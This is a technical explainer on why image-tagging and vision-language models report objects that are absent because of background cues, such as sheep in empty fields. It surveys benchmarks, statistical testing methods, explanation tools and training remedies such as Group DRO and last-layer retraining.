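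Three models would be unlikely to arrive at "hill" independently if the scenery made no difference. But they saw largely the same pictures, so a few hillside pictures where the annotators missed the sheep could have skewed the count for all three. Hosseini and colleagues dropped three other kinds of object from this test because COCO's labels so often miss them. The sheep row is therefore suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the averages over all the objects.

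### Does the error come from the picture or from the language?

To get closer to an empty scene, Hosseini and colleagues took pictures that did contain the object and deleted the patches that covered it before the encoder processed them. They also asked about pictures that were completely black. The COCO hallucination rates were much higher than with ordinary photographs:

| Model | Object deleted, with cue | Object deleted, without cue | Black picture |
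|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 35.3% | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.8% | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 40.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

The strongest cue for sheep was a barn in Qwen2-VL and Llama and a hill in LLaVA, with gaps of 9 to 11 points. The sheep pictures are closer to Shane's hillsides than the other animal pictures are, because a photograph of a flock with the sheep taken out mostly shows the place where they stood.

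The rates themselves may be unreliable, because the models were not trained on pictures with missing patches. The hole may also reveal the object's outline, and related items such as a lead or a saddle may remain. Hosseini and colleagues deleted a monkey from a picture and asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with it, and the model reported nothing. It did notice a problem when they blacked the monkey out instead, leaving a floating silhouette. That is reassuring, but a model's answer to such a question isn't a reliable account of what influenced it. The difference in rates between pictures with and without the cue is better evidence, because both sets had missing patches.

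A black picture shows neither grass nor sheep, so any "yes" must come from the constant and the wording. At most 5.5 per cent of the answers were "yes", far fewer than with the deleted objects. This suggests that a general tendency to answer "yes" explains only a small part of the error. The language model could still be a source of the error, because an encoder might correctly pass on "hill" and the language model might then add the sheep. A black picture can't reveal this, since it has no hill to pass on.

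Hosseini and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen2-VL's encoder without the language model. They averaged the encoder's output over all the patches of each picture and, for each of 15 ImageNet classes, trained a simple classifier on these averages. The classifiers found the objects about 8 percentage points more often when the usual surroundings were present, compared with about 6 points for the complete model. They conclude that the bias exists within the encoder.

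The encoder probably contributes to the error, but the test can't show how much. It measured only missed detections. The new classifiers learned from ordinary pictures, in which objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, so they could have picked up the shortcut themselves even if the encoder represents object and scenery separately. Averaging over patches also gives large backgrounds more weight. And the gaps for each class in the encoder test only loosely matched those in the complete model (the correlation was 0.25, or 0.48 when based on rank).

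### Changing the question

If the language model caused most of the error, better instructions might be expected to help. Hosseini and colleagues tried five alternatives to the plain question on Spurious ImageNet. The figures are hallucination rates:

| Instruction | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority of three wordings | 8.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
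| Describe the picture first, then answer | 4.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Describe all objects and beware of the background | 16.4% | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| The same warning with a list of likely cues | 5.5% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Plain question with a warning about the strongest cue | 4.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The general warning worsened the results in all three models. The reason is unclear, because the same instruction also told the model to describe every object and not to ignore real ones. Naming the misleading cue helped Qwen2-VL but made little difference to Llama, even though the researchers had found that cue by testing the model on the same kind of object.

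Asking the models to describe the picture first more than halved the false detections in two of them, so Hosseini and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that none of the instructions is significantly better than the plain question. But those two models also missed more real objects in unusual surroundings. The share they found fell from 91.9 to 82.3 per cent for Qwen2-VL and from 85.2 to 72.0 per cent for LLaVA. Much of the improvement may therefore be a general shift towards answering "no", like a higher threshold in a tagging service. Llama, by contrast, made about a third fewer false detections and found almost as many real objects as before.

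### Asking about objects that would fit

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested four models on 50 questions from POPE, then changed the object in each question and kept the picture the same. One original question asked about a truck in a rural scene with a cow, where there was no truck. The researchers asked instead about a sheep, which was also absent but would fit the scene. For questions about objects that were present, they switched to an unexpected object that was also present, such as a vehicle at a baseball field. The models' scores fell from between 96 and 100 to around 60, on a scale where guessing gets about 50.

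Fifty hand-picked questions can't establish a rate, so Li and colleagues automated the procedure and produced 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO pictures. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a picture and asked whether a smaller one was also likely to be there. If GPT-5 answered "no" but the smaller object was present, that object could be used in a question. To find plausible absent objects, they used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with short descriptions, to score a sentence such as "an image contains a sheep" for each absent object. The highest-scoring objects were used in questions.

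A comparison with randomly chosen absent objects shows how much the choice matters. These are the hallucination rates:

| Model | Random absent object | Plausible absent object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 47.0% |

The last row is useful because Grounding DINO is a detector. It matches regions of a picture with words and writes no answer, yet its rate rose by more than that of any of the language models. A model can evidently make this error without generating any text. (Its rate depends on a threshold of 0.25, and a higher threshold would lower both figures.)

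The full test covered 18 multimodal models. GPT-5 wrongly reported 11 to 13 per cent of the plausible but absent objects (the paper's figures differ slightly) and missed 29 per cent of the unexpected objects that were present. The comparison on missed objects is a little unfair to GPT-5, since GPT-5 itself had picked those objects as unlikely. Both kinds of error have to be counted because a model can avoid one kind by always giving the same answer. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question and so had a hallucination rate of zero, while Chameleon-7B answered "yes" to 99 per cent of the questions.

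A high CLIP score doesn't always mean that an object suits the scenery. CLIP may give "sheep" a high score because a cow in the image looks like one, and a multimodal model with a similar encoder could make the same mistake. Li and colleagues checked 150 of the absent-object questions by hand and found 3 faulty and 60 borderline. They also sorted some of the errors that three leading models made in every wording of the question. In about half of these, the scene as a whole suggested the wrong answer, and most of the others involved objects that usually appear together. This suggests that scenery is a large part of the problem, but the benchmark doesn't measure its effect separately.

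Li and colleagues also tried to remove the error through training. They had Qwen3-VL-8B write several answers, with its reasoning, to each of 600 questions of the same kind about other COCO pictures. An answer earned one point for a correct "yes" or "no" and one for the required format, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The hallucination rate on the benchmark fell from 15.3 to 10.2 per cent, and the share of real objects that the model found rose from 74.6 to 75.9 per cent. Before this training, telling the model to think step by step had raised the hallucination rate to 17.7 per cent.

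The improvement therefore doesn't come only from answering "no" more often. But the training and test questions came from the same collection and procedure, so part of it may come from practice at this kind of question. The score rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on a sample from AMBER, a separate test of objects, their properties and their relations, but barely changed on a sample of visual illusions and figures.

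### Models of 2026

A limited search found no test that isolates background cues in the leading commercial models of 2026. The most recent commercial model in the studies above is GPT-5, from August 2025. Besides the results on plausible objects, there are figures for how often it misses objects that are present. For example, Hosseini and colleagues found that it recognised a gymnast's horizontal bar 22.7 percentage points more often when a foam pit was in the picture, although this is again the largest of several gaps.

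Newer tests use openly available models. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses software to repaint pictures so that objects no longer appear with the things that usually accompany them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks offer little control over whether an answer depends on the object or the background. Its experiments include Qwen 3.5, but only a version with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

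*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures from which an object has been removed. The researchers found pairs of things that usually appear together, such as a skateboard and its wheels, used an image-editing model to erase one of them, and asked about the missing one. The test has 1,595 such pictures, with 12 questions each. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 answered 48.0 per cent correctly, and the 9-billion version answered 43.2 per cent correctly.

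These low scores don't mean that the models report missing objects in half of all pictures, because many of the questions are deliberately misleading. One asks what material the wheels are made of and offers three materials before the correct answer, that there are no wheels. Another begins by stating that skateboards normally have four wheels. A wrong answer may result from the erased object's surroundings, the false assumption in the question, or both, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The skateboard example also differs from the sheep case because the missing wheels are part of another object in the picture.

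The results don't show that models reliably improve as they get larger or newer. Qwen3-VL scored 64.5 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 50.1 per cent with 4 billion, but the newer Qwen 3.5 scored lower than both. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the smaller Qwen 3.5's score by 4.2 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.6.

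## How can such errors be found before users find them?

The simplest way to find these errors is to send a service photographs of empty fields and count how many come back tagged "sheep". This requires no access to the model or its training data, so customers can do it as well as the company that built the service can. Shane did roughly this, but without a count or a control set. To measure an error rate, a tester needs to make a few decisions before sending any photographs.

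The fields in the test photographs must really be empty. If there is one distant sheep, a correct tag will look like a false detection, so two people should search each photograph at full zoom and drop any they disagree about. The photographs should also resemble the ones users will send, and being misclassified by a model should not be a reason for including them. Spurious ImageNet's images were selected that way, so it can't be used to measure how often a model makes these errors.

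The tester needs two more sets of photographs for comparison. Other photographs without sheep, such as streets, beaches and kitchens, show how often the service reports sheep regardless of the scene. Photographs of real flocks show whether the service can report sheep at all, since a service that never used the tag would make no errors on the photographs without sheep.

The tester should also set the threshold before seeing the scores, at the value the application will use. Otherwise, the tester can often find one threshold that makes the service look bad and another that makes it look harmless.

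### How many photographs are enough?

Suppose that the service tags 60 of 500 verified empty fields "sheep", and 2 of 500 other photographs without sheep. (These numbers are invented.) The false-detection rate for fields is 12 per cent, and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{500}} = 0.12 \pm 0.028,$$

or about 9 to 15 per cent. If many people repeated the test with new photographs, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. For the 2 errors in the other set, this formula gives a lower limit below zero, so a method that suits small counts, such as Wilson's, is better. It gives 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

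The result shows that something about the fields produces the tag, but not that the grass does. Fields also differ from streets and kitchens in their hills, walls and light. To find the cause, a tester could add photos of lawns, football pitches and brown hillsides.

The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent, but ten pictures from the same walk are not. If the 500 fields came from 50 walks, and results within a walk had a correlation of 0.5, the set would carry about as much information as 91 independent photographs. The interval would widen to about 5 to 19 per cent.

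A service that makes no errors in a test of 300 photographs may still have a true error rate of nearly 1 per cent. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in 300 independent photographs is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1 per cent this is 0.049, so about one such test in twenty would find no errors. For a service that receives 100,000 photographs of empty fields, a rate of nearly 1 per cent could mean almost 1,000 false reports of sheep. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate after $n$ photographs without an error is $3/n$, so lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 photographs without an error.

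When testers try hundreds of tag and scene pairings, a few pairings will look bad by chance. Testers should repeat the test on new photographs for any that stand out.

### An outside test of Azure

Martínez Gutiérrez (2019), in *Automated Image Captioning*, a master's thesis at the University of Geneva, tested Azure's captions from outside. She used ten of her own photographs of plants in Switzerland, which she had never posted online, so the service couldn't have learned from them. For each photograph she took the top-scoring caption in English and in Spanish, and 28 people per language rated the captions from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Ratings of 1 or 2 made up 50.4 per cent of the total for the English captions and 23.9 per cent for the Spanish ones.

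Some captions with high scores were wrong. The service described white flowers as "a yellow flower in the grass" with a score of 0.98, perhaps because it mistook the yellow anthers for petals. 22 of the 28 English raters gave this caption a 1 or a 2. The service also described some yellow flowers as white in English, with a score of 0.95, and as yellow in Spanish, with a score of 0.69.

This is useful evidence that a high caption score doesn't guarantee correct details, but the thesis can't be used to estimate a false-detection rate because it has no set of empty scenes and no control set. Ten photographs would also be too few. Even if a service made no errors on ten empty fields, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

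The ratings also have problems. A low mark can mean that a caption is wrong or only that it is vague, and Martínez Gutiérrez herself suggests that narrower questions, for example about colour, might have worked better. Her main statistics measure whether the raters agreed with each other, not whether the captions were right. One of these statistics also looks mistaken. She reports almost no association between the English raters' rankings (0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet 25 of the 28 gave a low mark to the caption that called a violet flower pink, and only 3 gave one to the caption of a willow. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a sheep in this picture?" would avoid most of these problems.

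### Editing the same photograph

Two sets of photographs always differ in more ways than the tester intends. Editing a photograph reduces this problem because the tester can change only one thing. To test for false detections, the tester erases the sheep from a photograph of a flock and fills the gap with grass. If the service still reports sheep, the background was probably enough to produce the tag. To test for missed detections, the tester pastes the same sheep into a photograph of a kitchen and checks whether the service still reports them.

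Shane's post left open whether one model makes both errors. These edits can answer that question because they use the same sheep, model and threshold.

Cutting and pasting can itself change the answer, so each sheep should be pasted into a second field as well as a kitchen. Suppose a tester does this with 200 sheep, and the service reports 148 of them in both places, 44 only in the field, 4 only in the kitchen and 4 in neither. Only the 48 sheep with different results are evidence of whether the background matters. If it had no effect, they should split about evenly, and a split of 44 to 4 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

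Erasing is harder to check because the software may leave a shadow or a tuft of wool, or even paint in another sheep. A plain mask is no better. A tight one shows the animal's shape and, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, a larger one can hide much of the picture. A person should look at every edited photograph. It also helps to erase an equally large patch of bare grass from the original. This should hardly change the score.

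All of these tests need only the service's outputs, but they will miss errors in scenes that the tester doesn't think to photograph, such as empty fields or bird feeders.

### What heatmaps can and can't show

A developer who has the network itself can look at which parts of a picture raised a score. For a network that averages its features over $N$ positions, this is simple arithmetic. If $\phi_c(j)$ is the strength of feature $c$ at position $j$ and $w_c$ is its weight for "sheep", then

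$$z_{\text{sheep}} = b+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\phi_c(j)\Big).$$

A heatmap colours each position by the sum in brackets. GradCAM, a widely used method, does something similar for other kinds of network. If an empty hillside gets the tag "sheep" and the heatmap is red over a pale boulder, the network probably took the boulder for a sheep. If the heatmap is red over the whole slope, the grass is the more likely cause.

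A heatmap shows which area of a picture a model relied on, but often doesn't show what in that area mattered. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) describe a heatmap that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. When they changed the picture to strengthen the feature the heatmap represented, the wires became more prominent, which showed that the feature was responding to the wires. They also warn that a heatmap can't reveal a cue with no particular place in the picture, such as a person's gender. Even the location is approximate, because the features at one position depend on a wide area around it.

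A cue that nobody suspects is harder to find. A person who already suspects grass can check whether the heatmap shows red over the grass, but others may see red over and around a flock and find nothing odd, even though the grass alone would have produced the tag. Julius Adebayo and colleagues titled their 2022 paper on this problem *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, and Neuhaus and colleagues say such methods have a mixed record of finding spurious features. Looking through heatmaps by hand is also slow and prone to confirmation bias, according to *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

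Software can do part of the search. To list the objects that seemed to trigger each label, Dammu, Feng and Shah (2023), in *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification*, combined heatmaps with a program that outlines and names the objects in a picture. For "traffic cop", the list included a car, a motorcycle and a truck. A person still has to decide which associations are a problem, and the study covered only categories of people.

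### Searching a network's features

Neuhaus and colleagues needed a way to find unsuspected features across all 1,000 ImageNet classes without anyone looking through a million heatmaps. Their method uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the main patterns of variation in a set of measurements. It has four steps.

They begin with the 2,048 features that the network computes just before its last layer. For a class $k$, they multiply each feature by its weight for that class:

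$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The result lists how much each feature adds to the score for, say, "hummingbird" in picture $x$.

Next they collect these lists for all the training pictures of the class, subtract the average list, and find the principal components. These are the combinations of features that vary most from picture to picture, each at right angles to the others. One component might separate hummingbirds at feeders from hummingbirds in the air. The class's number before softmax is then a sum with one term per component:

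$$z_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\text{constant}$$

So $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ contributes to "hummingbird" in a given picture.

The third step turns the components into images that a person can inspect. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, a program starts with a plain grey image and adjusts its pixels in 200 small steps to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. The program then keeps the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. One of the images for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird. If the network still confidently classifies such an image as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful spurious feature.

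Finally, a person looks at the ten images for each class, along with the five training pictures in which each component is strongest and their heatmaps. The person marks a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the five pictures consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlight areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The first reviewer marked 337 components, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second reviewer checked them.

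The method needs the network's weights and training pictures, and the network must be adversarially robust, because with an ordinary one the third step produces meaningless noise. The robust network that Neuhaus and colleagues used labels only 57.4 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, so a developer would be searching a less accurate model than the one in use. Even so, many of the features carried over to ordinary models. Once the search has identified feeders as a possible cause of errors, anyone can send photographs of feeders to a closed service and count the errors.

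### Two searches with different blind spots

Singla and Feizi had earlier searched ImageNet with a simpler method. They also multiplied a robust network's features by the class weights, but for each class they then averaged the results over the pictures that the network assigned to it and kept the five individual features with the highest averages. Five crowd workers judged each feature from five pictures, their heatmaps and versions of the pictures that exaggerated the feature. Across 232 classes, the majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be part of the background or of a separate object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them.

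That is about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found, but the totals aren't comparable because Singla and Feizi looked for any spurious feature, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful ones and used stricter criteria. Singla and Feizi also missed the feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the plants around koalas, although the network they studied relied on them too.

A possible reason is that Singla and Feizi's search ranks features by their average contribution to the score, while PCA looks for high variance. If a feeder appears in 15 per cent of a class's pictures and adds 6 to the score when it does, its average contribution is only 0.9, so the search would rank it low. The variance of its contribution is 4.6, which PCA would probably detect.

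Grass may be the reverse case. In the invented training set, it adds 5.9 in 95 per cent of the sheep pictures, and the shape of the animal adds 4.6 in half of them. Grass has the higher average, 5.6 against 2.3, but the lower variance, 1.7 against 5.3. If every sheep picture had the same amount of grass, the variance would be zero, and PCA would include the grass in the constant. The amount of grass varies in real pictures, but PCA is still most likely to rank features too low when they are nearly always present, as such a background is. A developer worried about false reports of sheep would therefore benefit from running both searches.

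Singla and Feizi's search can also flag spurious features that have little effect on a model's predictions. They tested for this by adding noise to either the object or the spurious region. For "drake", a standard ResNet-50 lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy when the noise was in a spurious region and less than 5 when it was on the bird. Across all the classes, however, the four models they tested showed no clear difference between the two kinds of region. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how many of these features are harmful.

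### Starting from the mistakes

Another approach is to collect the pictures that a model got wrong and look for what they have in common. This needs only the model's answers and a set of pictures with correct labels.

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, automates the search for such errors in three steps. First, CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers that can be compared with text. Next, a clustering program groups pictures that look alike and have similar correct labels and answers from the image-recognition model. One group might consist of false detections of birds in empty skies. Finally, the program subtracts the typical list of numbers for the group's most common class from the typical list for the group, and finds the phrase that best matches the difference.

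To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 cases in which they already knew which group of inputs the model got wrong. The cases included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36 per cent of cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23 per cent. A model may therefore still have such errors when Domino finds none.

For errors caused by a misleading correlation, the kind that matters for sheep, the simpler method of sorting pictures by correct label and model answer worked better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense, because if a model reports birds in empty skies, its false bird detections will mostly be pictures of skies. A developer could therefore begin by looking through every picture wrongly tagged "sheep".

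Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, used captions to summarise such a list. A captioning program describes the wrongly labelled pictures of a class, and another program extracts the common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by how much better it matches the errors than the correct answers:

$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,\text{wrong})-\text{sim}(a,\text{correct})$$

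For a network that mistook waterbirds on land for landbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" scored 2.27. "Bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both sets about equally well.

These keywords are easy to misread because they don't always name the cue that misled the network. "Forest" describes the waterbirds that the network missed, but the network's shortcut was to associate waterbirds with water. For a sheep detector, the missed sheep might produce the keyword "kitchen", and only the false detections would produce "field". In ImageNet, the keyword "flower" appeared for images of ants that CLIP had labelled "bee", and in that case the keyword does name the misleading cue.

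Wrong labels can also produce a keyword. "Bee" turned up among pictures labelled "fly" because they showed bees. The captioning program may also make the error under investigation itself and describe an empty field as a field of sheep. Kim and colleagues tried five captioning programs, which all produced the main keywords, such as "forest" and "beach", but differed on details such as "lake".

More fundamentally, none of these methods can find an error that the labelled pictures don't trigger. If the set has no empty fields, for example, they can't reveal that a service reports sheep in empty fields. For this reason, Singla and Feizi chose their features without looking at errors. SpurLens, the 2025 method behind many of the multimodal results above, avoids part of the problem by having a language model suggest the cues.

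### Generating the missing photographs

If the test set has no pictures of a rare combination, an image generator can make them. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated pictures of flies until a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled 20 of them "bee". They used a captioning program to describe the mislabelled pictures, then generated new pictures from the captions to check whether these caused more errors. They also shortened the captions to find out which details mattered.

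The phrase "it is on a flower" made the error more common. The ResNet labelled 0.0014 per cent of the ordinary flies "bee", compared with 0.72 per cent of the flies on flowers, a rate 497 times as high. Each rate is based on about 20 errors, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 270 to 920. The error was rare even on flowers, and finding the first 20 errors among ordinary flies took 1.4 million generated pictures.

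The evidence from real photographs is much weaker. Wiles and colleagues took 30 pictures of flies and 30 of flies on flowers from Google's image search. Two pictures in the second set were labelled "bee", compared with none in the first. If flowers made no difference, two errors would still fall in the same set about half the time.

This method needs only the classifier's answers, but it needs them for very large numbers of pictures, so the classifier must take little computation to run. The image generator also introduces errors. About 9 per cent of the crayfish it produced were blue, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is, and it produced the wrong object for 1.45 per cent of unambiguous requests. The method can also miss worse problems than those it finds. The search found that a green background made the classifier more likely to label a Persian cat as a snow leopard, but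 snow, which the researchers tested themselves, had five times the effect.

The generator may well associate green fields with sheep, as the classifier does, because it also learned from captioned pictures. A request for an empty green hillside could return one with sheep on it, so someone has to check generated fields for sheep as carefully as photographed ones.

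## What changes to data and training reduce the error?

The most direct remedy is to add photographs of empty fields to the training set, so that the network gives less weight to grass as evidence of sheep. Researchers have worked more on other remedies, which change how a network trains or how it uses its features afterwards, and have mostly tested them on pictures that all contain an object. In the few tests on scenes without the object, these remedies partly reduced the error. One method reduced the effect of misleading cues on false detections by about a quarter, and another helped a weak classifier a lot but strong ones only slightly.

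### Adding the missing photographs

The invented training set has 950 photographs of sheep on grass and 450 of grass without sheep. If a developer adds $N$ empty fields, the share of grassy photographs that contain sheep becomes

$$P(\text{sheep}\mid\text{grass})=\frac{950}{1400+N}$$

The developer can also add sheep in unusual places, such as kitchens and cars. The table shows the scores that best fit each collection if the shape detector stays the same:

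| Photographs added | P(sheep given grass) | Score of a field with no detected sheep | Score of a detected sheep off grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 52% | 23% |
| 500 empty fields | 50% | 34% | 23% |
| 4,050 empty fields | 17% | 10% | 23% |
| 2,600 empty fields and 2,600 sheep off grass | 24% | 14% | 94% |

Adding photographs of empty fields doesn't fix the error with the sheep in the kitchen, so fixing both errors requires photographs of empty fields and of sheep away from grass. In the last row, sheep are equally common with and without grass, so grass is no longer evidence of sheep. Achieving this with empty fields alone would require adding about 162,000 photographs.

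With 500 added fields and a threshold of 0.5, the model tags a field only when it detects a sheep. On the original 10,000 photographs, its false detections drop from 450 to about 5, but its missed detections rise from 50 to 525, because it had been recognising half the flocks only by the grass around them. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 95.0 to 94.7 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error matters more to the user.

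A better shape detector would reduce this trade-off, and the added images of empty fields may help produce one. A flock the detector misses now scores 0.34 instead of 0.52, so training has a larger error to correct and can correct less of it by relying on grass.

The added photographs need checking, because a field labelled empty that contains a distant flock trains the detector to ignore small sheep. If two people each spend a minute on every photograph, checking 2,600 fields takes about 87 hours of work in total. That is practical for one tag but not for thousands, although they could check for cows and horses at the same time. Photographs of sheep in kitchens, which are easy to verify, are hard to find. Dammu and colleagues note that web searches for unusual combinations often return unsuitable pictures, so they also generated some.

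There is little published evidence on whether adding empty pictures helps. *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection*, a short report from 2020, mentions only "slight improvements" from training on both pictures with the objects and pictures without them. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds is an easier way to break the link between object and background. In *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), combining every object with every background raised accuracy from 47.4 to 48.5 per cent, a gain no larger than the stated uncertainty of the first figure. Combining objects only with backgrounds from their own class worked much better, presumably because the test pictures had ordinary backgrounds, so learning them helped.

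### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who can't get more photographs can make the rare ones count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so a group with 50 pictures hardly affects it. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

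Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture.

In the sheep example, ordinary training produces a model with an average loss of 3.66 on sheep off grass, 0.77 on empty fields, 0.34 on sheep on grass and 0.01 on everything else. Group DRO would therefore focus first on sheep off grass, and empty fields would gain influence only as that loss fell. At best, it reaches a loss of about 0.50 in every group, with a model that gives grass no weight. That model gives a score of 0.37 to any photograph without a detected shape, whether it shows a field or a street. Such scores are badly calibrated for the original collection, where almost none of the streets contain sheep.

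*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with using group DRO on large networks. A large network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, so the loss is near zero for every group and there is no worst-off group left to improve, even though the network still fails on new pictures from the rare groups. Group DRO worked only when Sagawa, Koh and colleagues also stopped training early or strongly penalized large weights. With those changes, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks.

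One of the image tasks was Waterbirds, the set of cut-out birds on land and water mentioned earlier. It has since become the standard test. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the usual version 95 per cent of the training birds are on the matching background. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

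### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs fewer labels. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) say in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining the last layer takes only minutes on a single graphics processor.

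The hypothesis behind it, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) explains, is that an ordinary network has already learned features of the object but gives the spurious ones too much weight. In the sheep example, refitting $b$, $a$ and $g$ on a balanced set leaves the shape weight at 4.6, lowers the grass weight from 5.9 to 0, and raises the constant from −5.8 to −0.7. The constant is now too high because half the images in the balanced set show sheep, compared with a tenth in the original. The developer can correct this by subtracting 2.2, and an empty field then scores 5 per cent.

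Changing only the last layer's weights cannot make a network recognise a small sheep if it never learned to do so. Nor can it separate a cue from the object's features if earlier layers have mixed them together.

### What newer comparisons find

A third approach, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a network once to find the pictures it gets wrong, then trains again with those pictures counting for more. The table gives results from two comparisons, *SAGE* (2026) and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*. UrbanCars is a harder test in which the scene and a second object are both misleading cues.

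| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group (*SAGE*) | Waterbirds, worst group (Wang and Lu) | UrbanCars, worst group (Wang and Lu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 89.8% | 66.2% |

All three methods clearly help, but the two comparisons disagree about which is best. A difference of two or three points between methods means little, because results for ordinary training vary far more than that between papers. On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 per cent with ordinary training, while Janouskova and colleagues got 88.5 per cent on a corrected version of the dataset.

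Wang and Lu also measured how much the background still influenced predictions. They compared each prediction with the prediction for the same picture without the cue, on a scale where 0 means that the cue no longer has any effect. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 0.64 and last-layer retraining scored 0.61, so networks that now label most of the difficult birds correctly may still rely heavily on the background. I would not read these scores as exact percentages, because ordinary training scored 0.89 when, by the paper's definition, an uncorrected network should score 1.

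Their own method replaces the features at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. It makes the replacement partway through the network, before the cue's influence has spread too far to remove locally. In their tests, the influence had typically spread that far about 60 per cent of the way through. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.8 per cent on Waterbirds and 77.3 per cent on UrbanCars, and the cue's remaining influence fell to 0.14 and 0.17. However, the method needs an outline of the cue in every picture, and outlining a background means finding the object first.

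Reweighting also cannot help if the training data has no examples of the rare groups. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds drops from 64.9 to 46.4 per cent when every training bird is on its usual background. The accuracy of LfF, a method that needs no group labels during training, drops from 79.1 to 61.5 per cent.

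### Does success on Waterbirds carry over to empty fields?

Every picture in Waterbirds contains a bird, so the test can't show whether a network reports birds in empty scenes. A network labels a waterbird on land correctly only if the bird counts for more than the background, or $a>g$ in the earlier notation. It leaves an empty hillside untagged only if $b+g<t$, which doesn't depend on the animal's weight, $a$.

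A method could therefore do well on Waterbirds without reducing the error that Shane found. In the sheep example, raising the shape weight from 4.6 to 7 would let the model recognise a detected sheep in a kitchen, but the empty hillside would still score 52 per cent. Group DRO and last-layer retraining lower the grass weight in the example, so they may well help with empty fields too. But Ming and colleagues' networks accepted about 60 per cent of birdless scenes even when the training backgrounds did not help predict the type of bird, which suggests that balancing the backgrounds isn't enough when no training picture is empty.

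*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. It recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like one's own problem. For a tagging service, that benchmark would include empty scenes.

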